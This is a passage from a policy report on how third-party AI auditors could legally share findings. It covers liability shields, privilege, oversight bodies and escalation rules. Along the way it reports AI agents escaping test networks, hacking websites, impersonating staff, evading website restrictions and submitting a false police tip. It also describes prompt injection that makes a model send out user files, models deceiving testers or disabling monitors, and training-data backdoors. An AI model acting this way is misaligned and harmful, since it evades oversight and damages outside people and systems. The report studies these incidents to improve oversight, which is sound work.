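| Exemption from public-records laws | Makes the government withhold what it receives | Irrelevant to records that only a private custodian holds |
| No waiver of privilege | Preserves legal privilege and trade-secret protection for information given to the federal government | Doesn't mention sharing between companies |
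| Limits on regulators | Stops governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | Governments can still use it to develop cybersecurity rules and prosecute some crimes |

The Act may not release an auditor from a confidentiality agreement. It authorizes sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but another clause expressly preserves contracts and trade-secret rights. An auditor sued by a client for breach could cite the clause on dismissing lawsuits, but a court might well give more weight to the one preserving contracts. Auditors need such a release more than banks do, because auditors mostly report on other companies' models.

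Under the exception for crimes, federal agencies may use shared indicators to investigate and prosecute several offenses, including those in section 1030 of the federal criminal code, the main law against computer hacking. In July 2026, an auditor that told the government about a model's break-in could therefore have supplied evidence against its client or itself.

The Act also doesn't protect sharing with foreign governments. The two auditors that each held part of the evidence in late July were Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute. Irregular could apparently use the Act, since the definition of a private entity doesn't mention nationality. But the Institute is part of the British government, so an auditor that sent it an indicator would have to rely on other law.

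### Is it still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force at the start of December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The February extension did not change the Act's substance, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. That extension ran until 30 September, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

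Sources disagree about whether companies were protected during the lapses. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the February extension as retroactive to September 2025, which would cover both lapses. Bureaucracy Times, citing official guidance, treats both as periods without protection. The Act does continue to protect whatever companies shared before an expiry date.

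A longer renewal has support in both parties but is stuck in the Senate. The House's version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years, and 35 business groups have asked Congress to keep that provision (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Senate's version does not include an extension. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

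The lapses offer a rough test of how much legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had warned that without the Act companies might share less and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" (*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). But Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Six weeks is too short to show what a permanent loss would do, especially as companies expected Congress to act. The possibility that uncertainty discourages organizations from starting to share is more relevant here, because an auditors' exchange would be new.

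Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that organizations will share information. Sharing through the government's automated service fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, even though the Act was in force throughout. The think tank CNAS (2026) nevertheless credits the Act with demonstrably strengthening American cyber defenses.

### Three anomalies under the Act's definitions

The Act's key terms come from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A security control is a safeguard against unauthorized efforts to harm an information system or the information in it. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat such a control. Information needed to describe a vulnerability or a way of defeating a control counts as a threat indicator.

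Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, fits these definitions well. Suppose an auditor finds that text on a web page can make a model email its user's files to a stranger. The weakness lets an outsider get past the controls on those files, so the auditor could share it as an indicator. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a weapon is a harder case, because the safeguard it defeats protects the public rather than an information system.

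A model that deceives its tester usually falls outside the Act, because hiding errors or deliberately doing badly on a test doesn't necessarily put anyone's system at risk. The deception does fall within the Act if the model is trying to switch off a security monitor, or if an attacker planted the behavior.

Attackers may not need much access to do that. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An auditor who catches a model lying often can't tell whether an attacker or ordinary training caused it. The definition includes "anomalous activity that appears to indicate" a vulnerability, so the auditor can have some doubt, but needs more evidence than the lie itself.

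The Act arguably covers the misconfigured test environment. The barrier between Irregular's exercises and the internet protected other organizations' systems from unauthorized access, which would make it a security control and the open connection a vulnerability in it. The Act also covers information about the harm an incident caused. It would not cover information about a faulty scoring program that misjudges a model's accuracy, though such a program could mislead several auditors at once.

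The Act would also leave out much of the routine information that makes pooling useful. A report of 5,000 runs without an anomaly, for example, describes no threat. An exchange relying on the Act could therefore protect its reports of threats but not the run counts it needs to interpret them.

### What wider definitions would add

Daniel thinks the existing definitions arguably cover much of what companies need for AI, but wants Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", meaning the unauthorized distillation of a rival's model. Such attacks may be hard to fit under the current definitions, because the Act excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could either list new attack methods or write more general language that allows for future technology.

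Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, said uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. The office's November report lists long-term liability protection among 16 policy options.

Adding attacks specific to machine learning would cover poisoned training data and prompt injection, but not a model that starts to deceive people without any attacker's help. AI researchers often make the opposite choice. Wei and Heim's incident-reporting system, for instance, is designed for safety and rights incidents and leaves out attacks on AI systems. Auditors need a law that covers both, because they often have to share a finding before they know whether an attack caused it.

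### Hospitals and privileged reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports about failures that involve no attacker. Hospitals had been reluctant to write candid accounts of medical errors because an injured patient's lawyer could demand them. Under the Act, they can send these accounts to a patient safety organization. The federal health department lists such an organization after the organization certifies that it meets certain conditions. It must have contracts with more than one health care provider, which lets it compare providers. Health insurers can't run these organizations.

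Material that a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organization becomes "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, litigants can't obtain it or use it as evidence, and the public can't get it through records requests. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in identifiable form risks a fine. After removing identifying details, the organization can share what it has learned.

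The privilege does not cover medical records, bills and other original records, or information that the hospital keeps separately. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, the patient's lawyer can still obtain the operating notes and question the surgeon, but can't obtain the analysis that the hospital wrote for the patient safety organization.

Courts have disagreed about documents that serve two purposes:

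- In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to protect an incident report that state rules required the hospital to create.
- In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), the same court softened its position. Hospitals that met their state reporting duties could keep the rest of their material privileged.
- In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court sided with patients, who have a right under the state constitution to records of adverse medical incidents.
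- In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a document can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for something else.

The same disputes would probably arise in AI, because California and the European Union already require some incident reports from developers. If an auditor's findings went into both a mandatory report and the exchange, a court would have to decide which rules applied. A statute could prevent some of these disputes by stating that legally required reports are never privileged, and that copying facts from one into an exchange report doesn't expose the rest of the exchange report.

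The 2005 Act is a good model for protecting a report once the custodian has received it, but it doesn't help an auditor whose contract forbids sending the report.

### Why the aviation statutes would add little

The aviation statutes mainly restrict what the government can release. Section 40123 of the federal transportation code, from 1996, bars the FAA from disclosing safety information that companies provide voluntarily if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage such reports and that withholding them is consistent with its safety duties. In 2012 Congress added section 44735, which exempts several kinds of voluntary safety data from public-records requests, including pilots' reports and flight-recorder data.

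Neither section expressly lets an airline withhold its own copies from a court. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court gave pilots' voluntary reports a qualified privilege, which litigants can overcome if their need is great enough. After a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, another federal court declined to recognize one.

Copying these statutes would give AI auditors little protection. Public-records laws do not normally apply to a private custodian, so a subpoena is a greater risk to it than a journalist's records request.

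Companies may not be able to advise the government in private, because a 1972 law generally requires committees that advise federal agencies to meet in public. For almost two decades, the Department of Homeland Security used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) to exempt its meetings with infrastructure companies from that requirement. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, and a framework called ANCHOR-CI has since replaced it.

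Auditors who only compare findings with one another don't need such an exemption, because they aren't advising an agency. They might need one if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked them to jointly recommend rules. Even then, an exemption from open-meeting rules would not protect them from a client's lawsuit. A department can also withdraw this kind of arrangement without waiting for Congress, as happened with CIPAC.

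### Safe harbors proposed for AI

The Law Reform Institute has drafted an antitrust exemption called the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. Felstead quotes a version from May 2025, which closely follows the exemption in the 2015 Act but replaces cyber threats with "a frontier model risk". Companies could exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop conduct that would break antitrust law without the exemption.

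This would give companies a strong defense against private lawsuits over shared warnings, while the government could still intervene if an exchange turned into a cartel. It would not obviously protect an agreement to slow down, which is what the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege. Much would depend on how the final text defined a frontier model risk. Felstead sees considerable merit in the draft, but the draft addresses only antitrust, which is a smaller obstacle for auditors than their contracts are.

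Auditors may be able to get weaker antitrust protection without a new law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Members that notify the two agencies can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks joint work on red-teaming methods, which test a model by attacking it, would probably qualify. The law's definition of a venture also includes collecting and exchanging research information, so an auditors' exchange might qualify if its members signed a contract and didn't share information about prices or sales.

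Other proposals would protect companies that report their own failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. It combines them with independent investigations of serious incidents and rules on what data developers must preserve. The combination is sensible because a company could otherwise receive protection for a report and delete the transcripts needed to check it.

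IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability for taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it also suggests a deposit as an incentive. Developers would pay it before joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. An auditors' exchange could use such deposits without any change in the law.

A safe harbor could protect only auditors who meet published standards. Alexander Grant, the accounting firm that warned its clients about Consolidata, might have won its case if it had investigated first and the law had specified how much investigation was enough. A statute could set the same conditions as the urgent exception in the engagement clause, and require the auditor to preserve its evidence and leave out the client's name.

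Those standards should govern how the auditor shares a finding, but should not excuse a bad audit. Irregular would then have had protection for telling OpenAI about related incidents at other developers, but not for its part in leaving the test machines connected to the internet.

### Do shields hide negligence?

Legal shields can deprive injured people of evidence and let careless companies escape the consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) favors liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor. If a statute made everything sent to an exchange privileged, and one of the organizations that the models entered in 2026 wanted to sue, the developer could hide its worst transcripts by asking its auditor to submit them.

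The usual reply is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, as the 2005 Act does for hospitals. An auditor's analysis, the custodian's comparisons and the other auditors' comments would be privileged. A court could still obtain transcripts, system logs, test settings and employees' testimony, even if the exchange had copies of the records. The organization that sued would have the same evidence as it would without the exchange.

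But people can't ask for transcripts if they don't know that a model harmed them. A company might never learn that the strange traffic on its network came from an AI test. A statute should therefore make protection conditional on someone telling the affected organization within a fixed time. The developer would normally do this, but the auditor would have to if the developer refused.

It is harder to decide whether warnings should be usable as evidence of what a developer knew. If an exchange warned a developer in March that its model had a dangerous fault, and the fault injured someone in June, the warning may be the best proof of negligence. Keeping such warnings secret would most protect the developers that ignored them. But if every warning could become evidence, developers might prefer not to receive any.

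One compromise would keep the auditor's analysis privileged but let a court see the date of the warning, the type of anomaly and what the developer did next. Developers would still dislike this, but they would have a reason to respond to warnings. By contrast, the 2015 Act expressly creates no duty to act on shared information, although it leaves existing legal duties in place.

### What a statute for auditors would need

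A new statute would have to override confidentiality agreements to some extent. If it overrode them completely, developers might give auditors less access. It could instead let an auditor send the minimal record of each engagement to an approved custodian, regardless of the contract. Transcripts would remain subject to the contract. The client could correct errors in the record but not stop the auditor from sending it.

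Congress made a similar exception in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gives individuals immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Most anomalies aren't violations of law, so auditors would need an exception that applied to more cases, though it could cover far less information about each one.

The checklist compares what auditors need with what the 2015 Act provides:

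| A statute for auditors should... | Does the 2015 Act do this? |
|---|---|
| Cover model misbehavior and faulty tests when no attacker is involved | Only if they threaten an information system |
| Cover run counts and reports of no anomalies | No |
| Allow a short report to the custodian despite a contract | No |
| Preserve trade secrets and privilege when a report goes to a private custodian | No, only when it goes to the federal government |
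| Make courts dismiss lawsuits over careful, good-faith sharing | Yes, for threat indicators |
| Keep analyses out of court but leave original records available | No, it creates no new privilege |
| Exempt technical exchanges from antitrust law, but not talks about prices or release dates | Yes, for threat indicators |
| Stop regulators from using a report to punish the client or auditor, but let them act on immediate danger | Partly, with exceptions for some crimes |
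| Cover sharing with allied governments' AI institutes | No |
| Require someone to notify any organization that a model has harmed | No |
| Remain in force for years, and protect earlier reports if it expires | It protects earlier reports, but since October 2025 no extension has lasted more than eight months |

The statute would also have to say expressly that it overrides state law, which governs most contracts and many trade-secret claims. If Congress requires audits, it could specify in the same bill what auditors may tell one another. One candidate is the FRONTIER bill, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as combining independent audits and incident reporting with limits on state AI laws.

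## Who should run the exchange, and should taking part be compulsory?

An auditor that sends a report to an exchange bears the burden, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Auditors will still send some warnings, but they probably won't send the routine reports that make an exchange useful unless someone requires them to. An overseer of auditors, a government office or an industry body could run the exchange. All three have precedents, but no existing body could do the whole job in its current form.

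### Why an auditor might keep a finding to itself

Safety testing depends on developers choosing to work with outside evaluators (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A developer that dislikes an auditor's candor can usually hire someone else next time. Auditors can also lose work because of findings even when the developer isn't unhappy with them. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents (Wright, *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*, 2026). The pause was sensible, but testing firms may have lost business because of it even if they had done nothing wrong.

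An auditor can be financially independent of its client and still see only what the client chooses. METR took no payment for its investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI still set the period that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July 2026. METR (2026) discloses that this scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

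The best evidence on who should pay comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the central payment contributed.

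Auditors can also sell their findings. A firm that discovers a test that exposes model errors that normally stay hidden could offer it to other developers, but if the firm gives the test to an exchange, its competitors can offer it too. Test methods are the easiest findings to share without upsetting clients, but they may be the findings auditors most want to keep. An exchange could credit the inventor publicly, or let the firm share the anomaly type at once and the full method a few months later. The delay would be risky if the method were the only way to find a serious fault.

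### When voluntary sharing fails

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that can each reach the same level of security for less money by sharing what they learn. But each would prefer to receive the other's information without sharing its own, so the arrangement breaks down unless the companies have some incentive to share.

A simplified case with two auditors, A and B, shows why. Each wants as much evidence as it would get from 3,000 test runs, and half of what one learns is useful to the other. If they share, each needs to make only 2,000 runs, because its partner's results are worth another 1,000. If only A stops sharing, A still has the equivalent of 3,000 runs, but B has just 2,000. B will probably stop too, and then each will have to make 3,000 runs again.

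Even successful sharing has a drawback in this example, since the two auditors now make 4,000 runs between them instead of 6,000. A very rare anomaly may be less likely to appear in the smaller number of runs. An exchange should therefore not let its members treat shared findings as a substitute for testing.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing information and spending on security each lead to more of the other, and sharing is more valuable in industries whose products are close substitutes. Gordon and colleagues' warning about free riders probably fits rival AI auditors better, though, because the companies in the model use security information to protect themselves and attract customers, whereas auditors sell the information itself.

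Free riding becomes more tempting as the exchange gains members. Suppose ten auditors each have one finding a year. Reporting it costs an auditor $20,000 in staff time and strained relations with the client. The report is worth $5,000 to each of the other nine, or $45,000 in total, but the auditor that sends it gets none of that. If the exchange expels members it catches withholding findings, an expelled auditor loses the $45,000 a year it would have received from the others' reports. Counting only one year of losses, reporting pays only if the exchange catches more than 44% of withheld findings. Reports on every engagement would make withheld findings easier to catch.

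### Accounts that nobody had to publish

Organizations sometimes publish accounts of incidents anyway. In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff during an outside alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs also published an account.

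Epoch AI had little reason to stay silent, because it was the agents' target and had lost no private data. Trajectory Labs had more to lose, so its account is better evidence that testers will disclose their own problems. But it could hardly expect to keep the incident secret once the target knew. Most anomalies auditors see affect nobody outside the test, so no outsider could publish them.

Other outsiders find incidents by looking for traces on the public internet. Transluce, a research lab that also evaluates AI systems, publishes such cases. One entry in its *Incident Investigations* describes a recurring anomaly in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, from three different developers, tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. Transluce could name the models because it was not working for any of the developers.

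This kind of investigation can be slow and uncertain. On 28 September, Transluce told the Canadian government about apparently failed attempts to hack the Library and Archives Canada website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce noted similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Outsiders also cannot see when a model deceives its tester on a closed network.

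### An overseer of auditors

American accounting firms already have an overseer that can read their clients' confidential information. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Every year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, without needing the client's consent. The law keeps what they collect out of lawsuits and public-records requests.

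The public part of an inspection report names the accounting firm but calls its clients "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on. Criticisms of how the firm controls quality stay private if it fixes the problems within a year. The board also publishes patterns across firms. For example, it reported that 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024 had at least one serious deficiency, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so these figures aren't estimates for all audits.

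An AI version of the PCAOB could overcome auditors' confidentiality agreements with clients, since a law could let its inspectors read every auditor's files despite those agreements. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed an audit oversight board for AI in *Outsider Oversight*, along with a national incident reporting system. A levy on developers could fund the board, much as listed companies pay for most of the PCAOB's budget. That would give the board a secure income, although developers would still choose and pay their own auditors.

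The PCAOB hides clients behind labels such as "Issuer A", which would work badly in AI. An accounting firm may have hundreds of listed clients, so the label could refer to any of them. If a report named an AI auditor with two known clients, readers would have a 50% chance of guessing the right one. An AI overseer should publish patterns without naming the auditor or the client, and keep the individual reports confidential.

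An overseer that hosted an exchange would also have to work much faster than the PCAOB, whose inspectors look for auditors' mistakes in finished audits, often months later. Such inspectors would be well placed to notice that three firms had all failed to check whether a test machine was online, but probably only long after the models had got out. The overseer would need a separate team to receive reports every day.

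Former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect, and the firm used them to improve its inspection results. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over this and over cheating on training exams. AI safety researchers also move often between developers, auditors and government, so the exchange should restrict the jobs its staff can take after they leave.

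The second concerns foreign auditors. For years, China did not let the PCAOB fully inspect firms there that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to stop trading in those companies' shares, and in 2022 the PCAOB gained full access for the first time. An American overseer could similarly reach an Israeli firm such as Irregular through its American clients, by requiring developers to hire only auditors that take part in the exchange.

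### A government office

Several governments already collect reports of AI incidents, but from developers rather than auditors. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American think tank AEI, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | What others learn |
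|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymized summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | An annual report from a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing routinely |

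California's Office of Emergency Services is the closest to being a custodian. It receives reports that name the developer, and these are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to the statutory text on CounselStack. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Members of the public, presumably including auditors, can also report incidents, but the law doesn't release auditors from their contracts.

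The office's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. CalMatters (2025) reports that the summary won't reveal which models were involved. That protects developers, but an annual summary is too slow to serve as a warning, because an incident from early January could take almost a year to appear in it.

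The summary may also contain little. Most of SB 53's categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behavior, where auditors are most likely to see it. California officials said that even OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. GovAI therefore recommends making developers report near misses, as well as incidents in training, testing and internal use.

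OpenAI notified the EU about that breach, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons across the industry. Four developers could each report the same fault to a regulator without learning that the others had found it too.

California could fix some of this soon. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight in November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, says the state still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incoming information about incidents, and concludes that California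 needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious ones.

At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models and could receive auditors' reports. The White House's AI task force is another possible host, although Geller reported that it faced problems with expertise and partnerships. Both exist by executive decision, so a later administration could close either one. Auditors may also hesitate to give sensitive records to an office whose purpose could soon change.

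The government institutes that test models could exchange findings across borders. Ten of them formed an international network in November 2024 and have since run joint tests. But they mostly rely on developers to grant access voluntarily, and a developer could restrict that access if it thought ten governments would read the results.

An institute that ran the exchange would also sometimes have to report on itself. In the UK institute's July test, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute notified GitHub and the affected parties before it published, and planned an outside review. That was a good response, but an exchange would need someone other than the institute to decide what to tell the other auditors about such an incident.

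### An industry body

The industry could set up an exchange fastest because it wouldn't need a new law. The Frontier Model Forum already has a channel and signed agreements, and the companies in the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Developers could extend either arrangement to their auditors. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors would enforce, according to Forkast.

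A body controlled by developers would have a conflict of interest, since its members would decide which of their own faults were worth reporting. It could also attract antitrust complaints if it shut out an auditor its members disliked. Auditors could run the body instead, but they would still depend on those developers for payment.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants. It still had not done so 18 months later, when operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake and their reactor partly melted.

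The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It inspects plants, shares reports of operating problems and rates each plant. The ratings are confidential, but the institute presents them to the companies' chief executives, who can see how they compare. Membership is legally voluntary, but the industry's mutual insurer requires it and considers the ratings when setting premiums. A federal regulator can also shut down a plant.

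AI developers' insurers don't require them to join an exchange, and no American agency licenses their models. Without pressures like these, an industry body would probably resemble the Forum's existing channel, which may work well but gives outsiders few ways to tell.

### Where the law already makes auditors talk

Article 45 of the EU's AI Act requires some auditors to exchange information whether or not their clients agree. It applies to notified bodies, which are organizations that a government has authorized to check products against EU rules. Each must tell the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate for a high-risk AI system or the approval of a company's quality management system. Each must also give notified bodies that assess the same types of system relevant information on issues relating to negative results, and to positive results if they ask.

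A notified body learns which company failed, and a legal duty of confidentiality stops it from passing this on. This is almost the reverse of an anonymized database. The rule about negative results comes close to what AI auditors need, because an explanation of why one system failed could help another auditor recognize the same fault.

However, Article 45 won't cover most of the auditors in this field. It concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in biometric identification or medical devices. The developers of many of these systems may assess themselves without a notified body. General-purpose models such as Claude or Gemini don't need a notified body's certificate. If Irregular tests an unreleased model for OpenAI, Article 45 doesn't require it to tell anyone what it finds.

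Notified bodies will also have little to exchange at first, because few companies will need a certificate until the EU's requirements for high-risk systems apply. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The EU has required a similar exchange for medical devices since well before the AI Act. Notified bodies, which approve the devices, had to tell one another about refusals, but the rule's effect depended on how strict they were, because a lenient body that approved an unsafe device had no refusal to report. In 2012, when the rule was already in force, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictional hip implant with a dangerous design and found notified bodies willing to approve it.

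A stricter medical devices law, which took effect in May 2021, requires notified bodies to inform one another when a manufacturer withdraws an application before a decision. This makes it harder for a company to avoid a refusal by withdrawing early. Article 45 does not expressly require this, although its broader duty to share negative results might cover some of these cases. The devices law also required notified bodies to record certificates in a shared European database. Using that part of the database became compulsory only on 28 May 2026, five years after the law took effect, and notified bodies had to rely on temporary arrangements until then. A compulsory exchange for AI auditors should have a working system before the duty begins, even if it is just a secure form and a few analysts.

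### What to make compulsory

Requiring auditors to take part would prevent free riding and make it harder for clients to blame them for reporting.

If sharing is compulsory, developers could respond by giving auditors less access. Suppose an anomaly occurs once in 2,000 runs and auditors need three cases to start an investigation. If only three of six auditors join a voluntary exchange, with 1,000 runs each, they have about a 19% chance of finding three cases between them. If a rule requires all six to join but developers halve each auditor's runs, the chance is still about 19%. Compulsory sharing therefore works best alongside a minimum level of access or testing.

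A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give the industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly. The requirement was not in the final law. Without one, a developer could avoid a compulsory exchange by not hiring an auditor.

The White House accord could fill that gap for its six companies for now. Each company could promise to hire only auditors that send the custodian a short record of every engagement. Congress or a state could later turn the promise into a legal duty and apply it to other developers. An accreditation program could also require auditors to send these records, though it would have to admit any firm that met its published standards.

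The duty to report should cover facts that someone can check, such as which model an auditor tested, how many runs it made and what kinds of anomaly it found. A duty to report anything "concerning" is much harder to enforce, because an auditor can always say it wasn't concerned. Sharing transcripts should stay voluntary except in an official investigation. If developers thought every transcript would leave the auditor's office, they would have good reason to let auditors create fewer.

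### Who has to act on a warning

An exchange can collect everything it needs and still fail to prevent harm, as the FAA did before the 2025 collision near Washington. Its rules should name the person or organization that has to act next, and by when. Auditors could start with something like this:

| What has happened | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor reports a case that stayed inside a test | The custodian looks for similar reports | 5 working days |
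| The anomaly appears at two developers, or three times at one | The custodian sends all auditors a test or log search, and they report the results | 10 working days |
| The anomaly appears at three or more developers | Each affected developer tells the custodian what it found and whether it has fixed the fault | 30 days |
| A model has acted on real people or outside systems | The auditor tells its client and the custodian, and the custodian warns the other auditors | 24 hours |
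| The same | The developer tells the people or organizations affected | 72 hours |
| Serious danger continues and the developer has not acted | The custodian gives the evidence to a government body | Immediately |

The custodian should count only cases that appear to be independent. Otherwise, one badly written scenario could trigger the second row by itself. Severity also has to override the count, so that auditors don't wait for a third break-in before acting. A shared scale would help them judge severity consistently. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents, at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute, on Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. Auditors would need another scale for faults in tests and scoring programs, which can do serious damage without any loss of control.

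Developers don't always tell the people affected quickly. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, 12 weeks later, according to Ortutay. Little harm resulted, but the police might have wanted to know sooner where the tip came from. When nobody can tell whose agent was responsible, as in the Canadian case, the custodian itself should notify the target. Such cases are one reason GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.

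An auditor should tell its client about a match in the client's model without revealing who else is affected. If the auditor has a conflict of interest, for example because its own test caused the fault, the custodian should tell the client directly.

The rules also need a deadline for telling the public. Software security has long had such deadlines. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of software flaws, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first contacting the software's maker, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, usually allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. These deadlines give companies time to fix the problem and a reason not to put it off. A fault in a model can take longer to repair than a flaw in ordinary software, so a custodian could describe the danger by the deadline but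 withhold the instructions for reproducing the fault.

A 45-day deadline starting on 27 July 2026, when Irregular heard from Anthropic, would have expired on 10 September. The custodian would then have published that one faulty test environment had affected four developers, and readers could probably have guessed that Google was the fourth. The custodian should therefore warn a developer a week before publishing, so that the developer can make its own announcement. Under these rules, the public would have learned about Google's incidents at least eight days earlier than it did.

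One member of the custodian's staff should have the authority to send an urgent warning without waiting for a committee. A small board could review the decision the next day and correct or withdraw the warning if it was wrong. Neither developers nor auditors should have a majority on that board, and any member whose company is involved should leave the room.
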